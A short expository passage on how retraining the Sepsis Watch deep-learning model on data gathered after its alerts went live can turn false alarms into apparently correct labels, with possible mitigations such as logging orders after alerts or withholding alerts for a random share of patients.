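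Retraining on data from after the alerts went live can also reinforce the model's false alarms. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes feedback loops in which Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis. If the model flags a patient by mistake, a cautious doctor may order a culture and antibiotics. If the patient's organ function worsens for another reason, the Sepsis-3 rule labels the patient as having sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction in the next round of training.

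Sites can limit this by recording which orders followed an alert, or by withholding alerts for a random share of patients and training the model on those patients. Hospitals that depend on the alerts may not agree to withhold them. The four health systems could not run both versions silently because they depended on the alerts.
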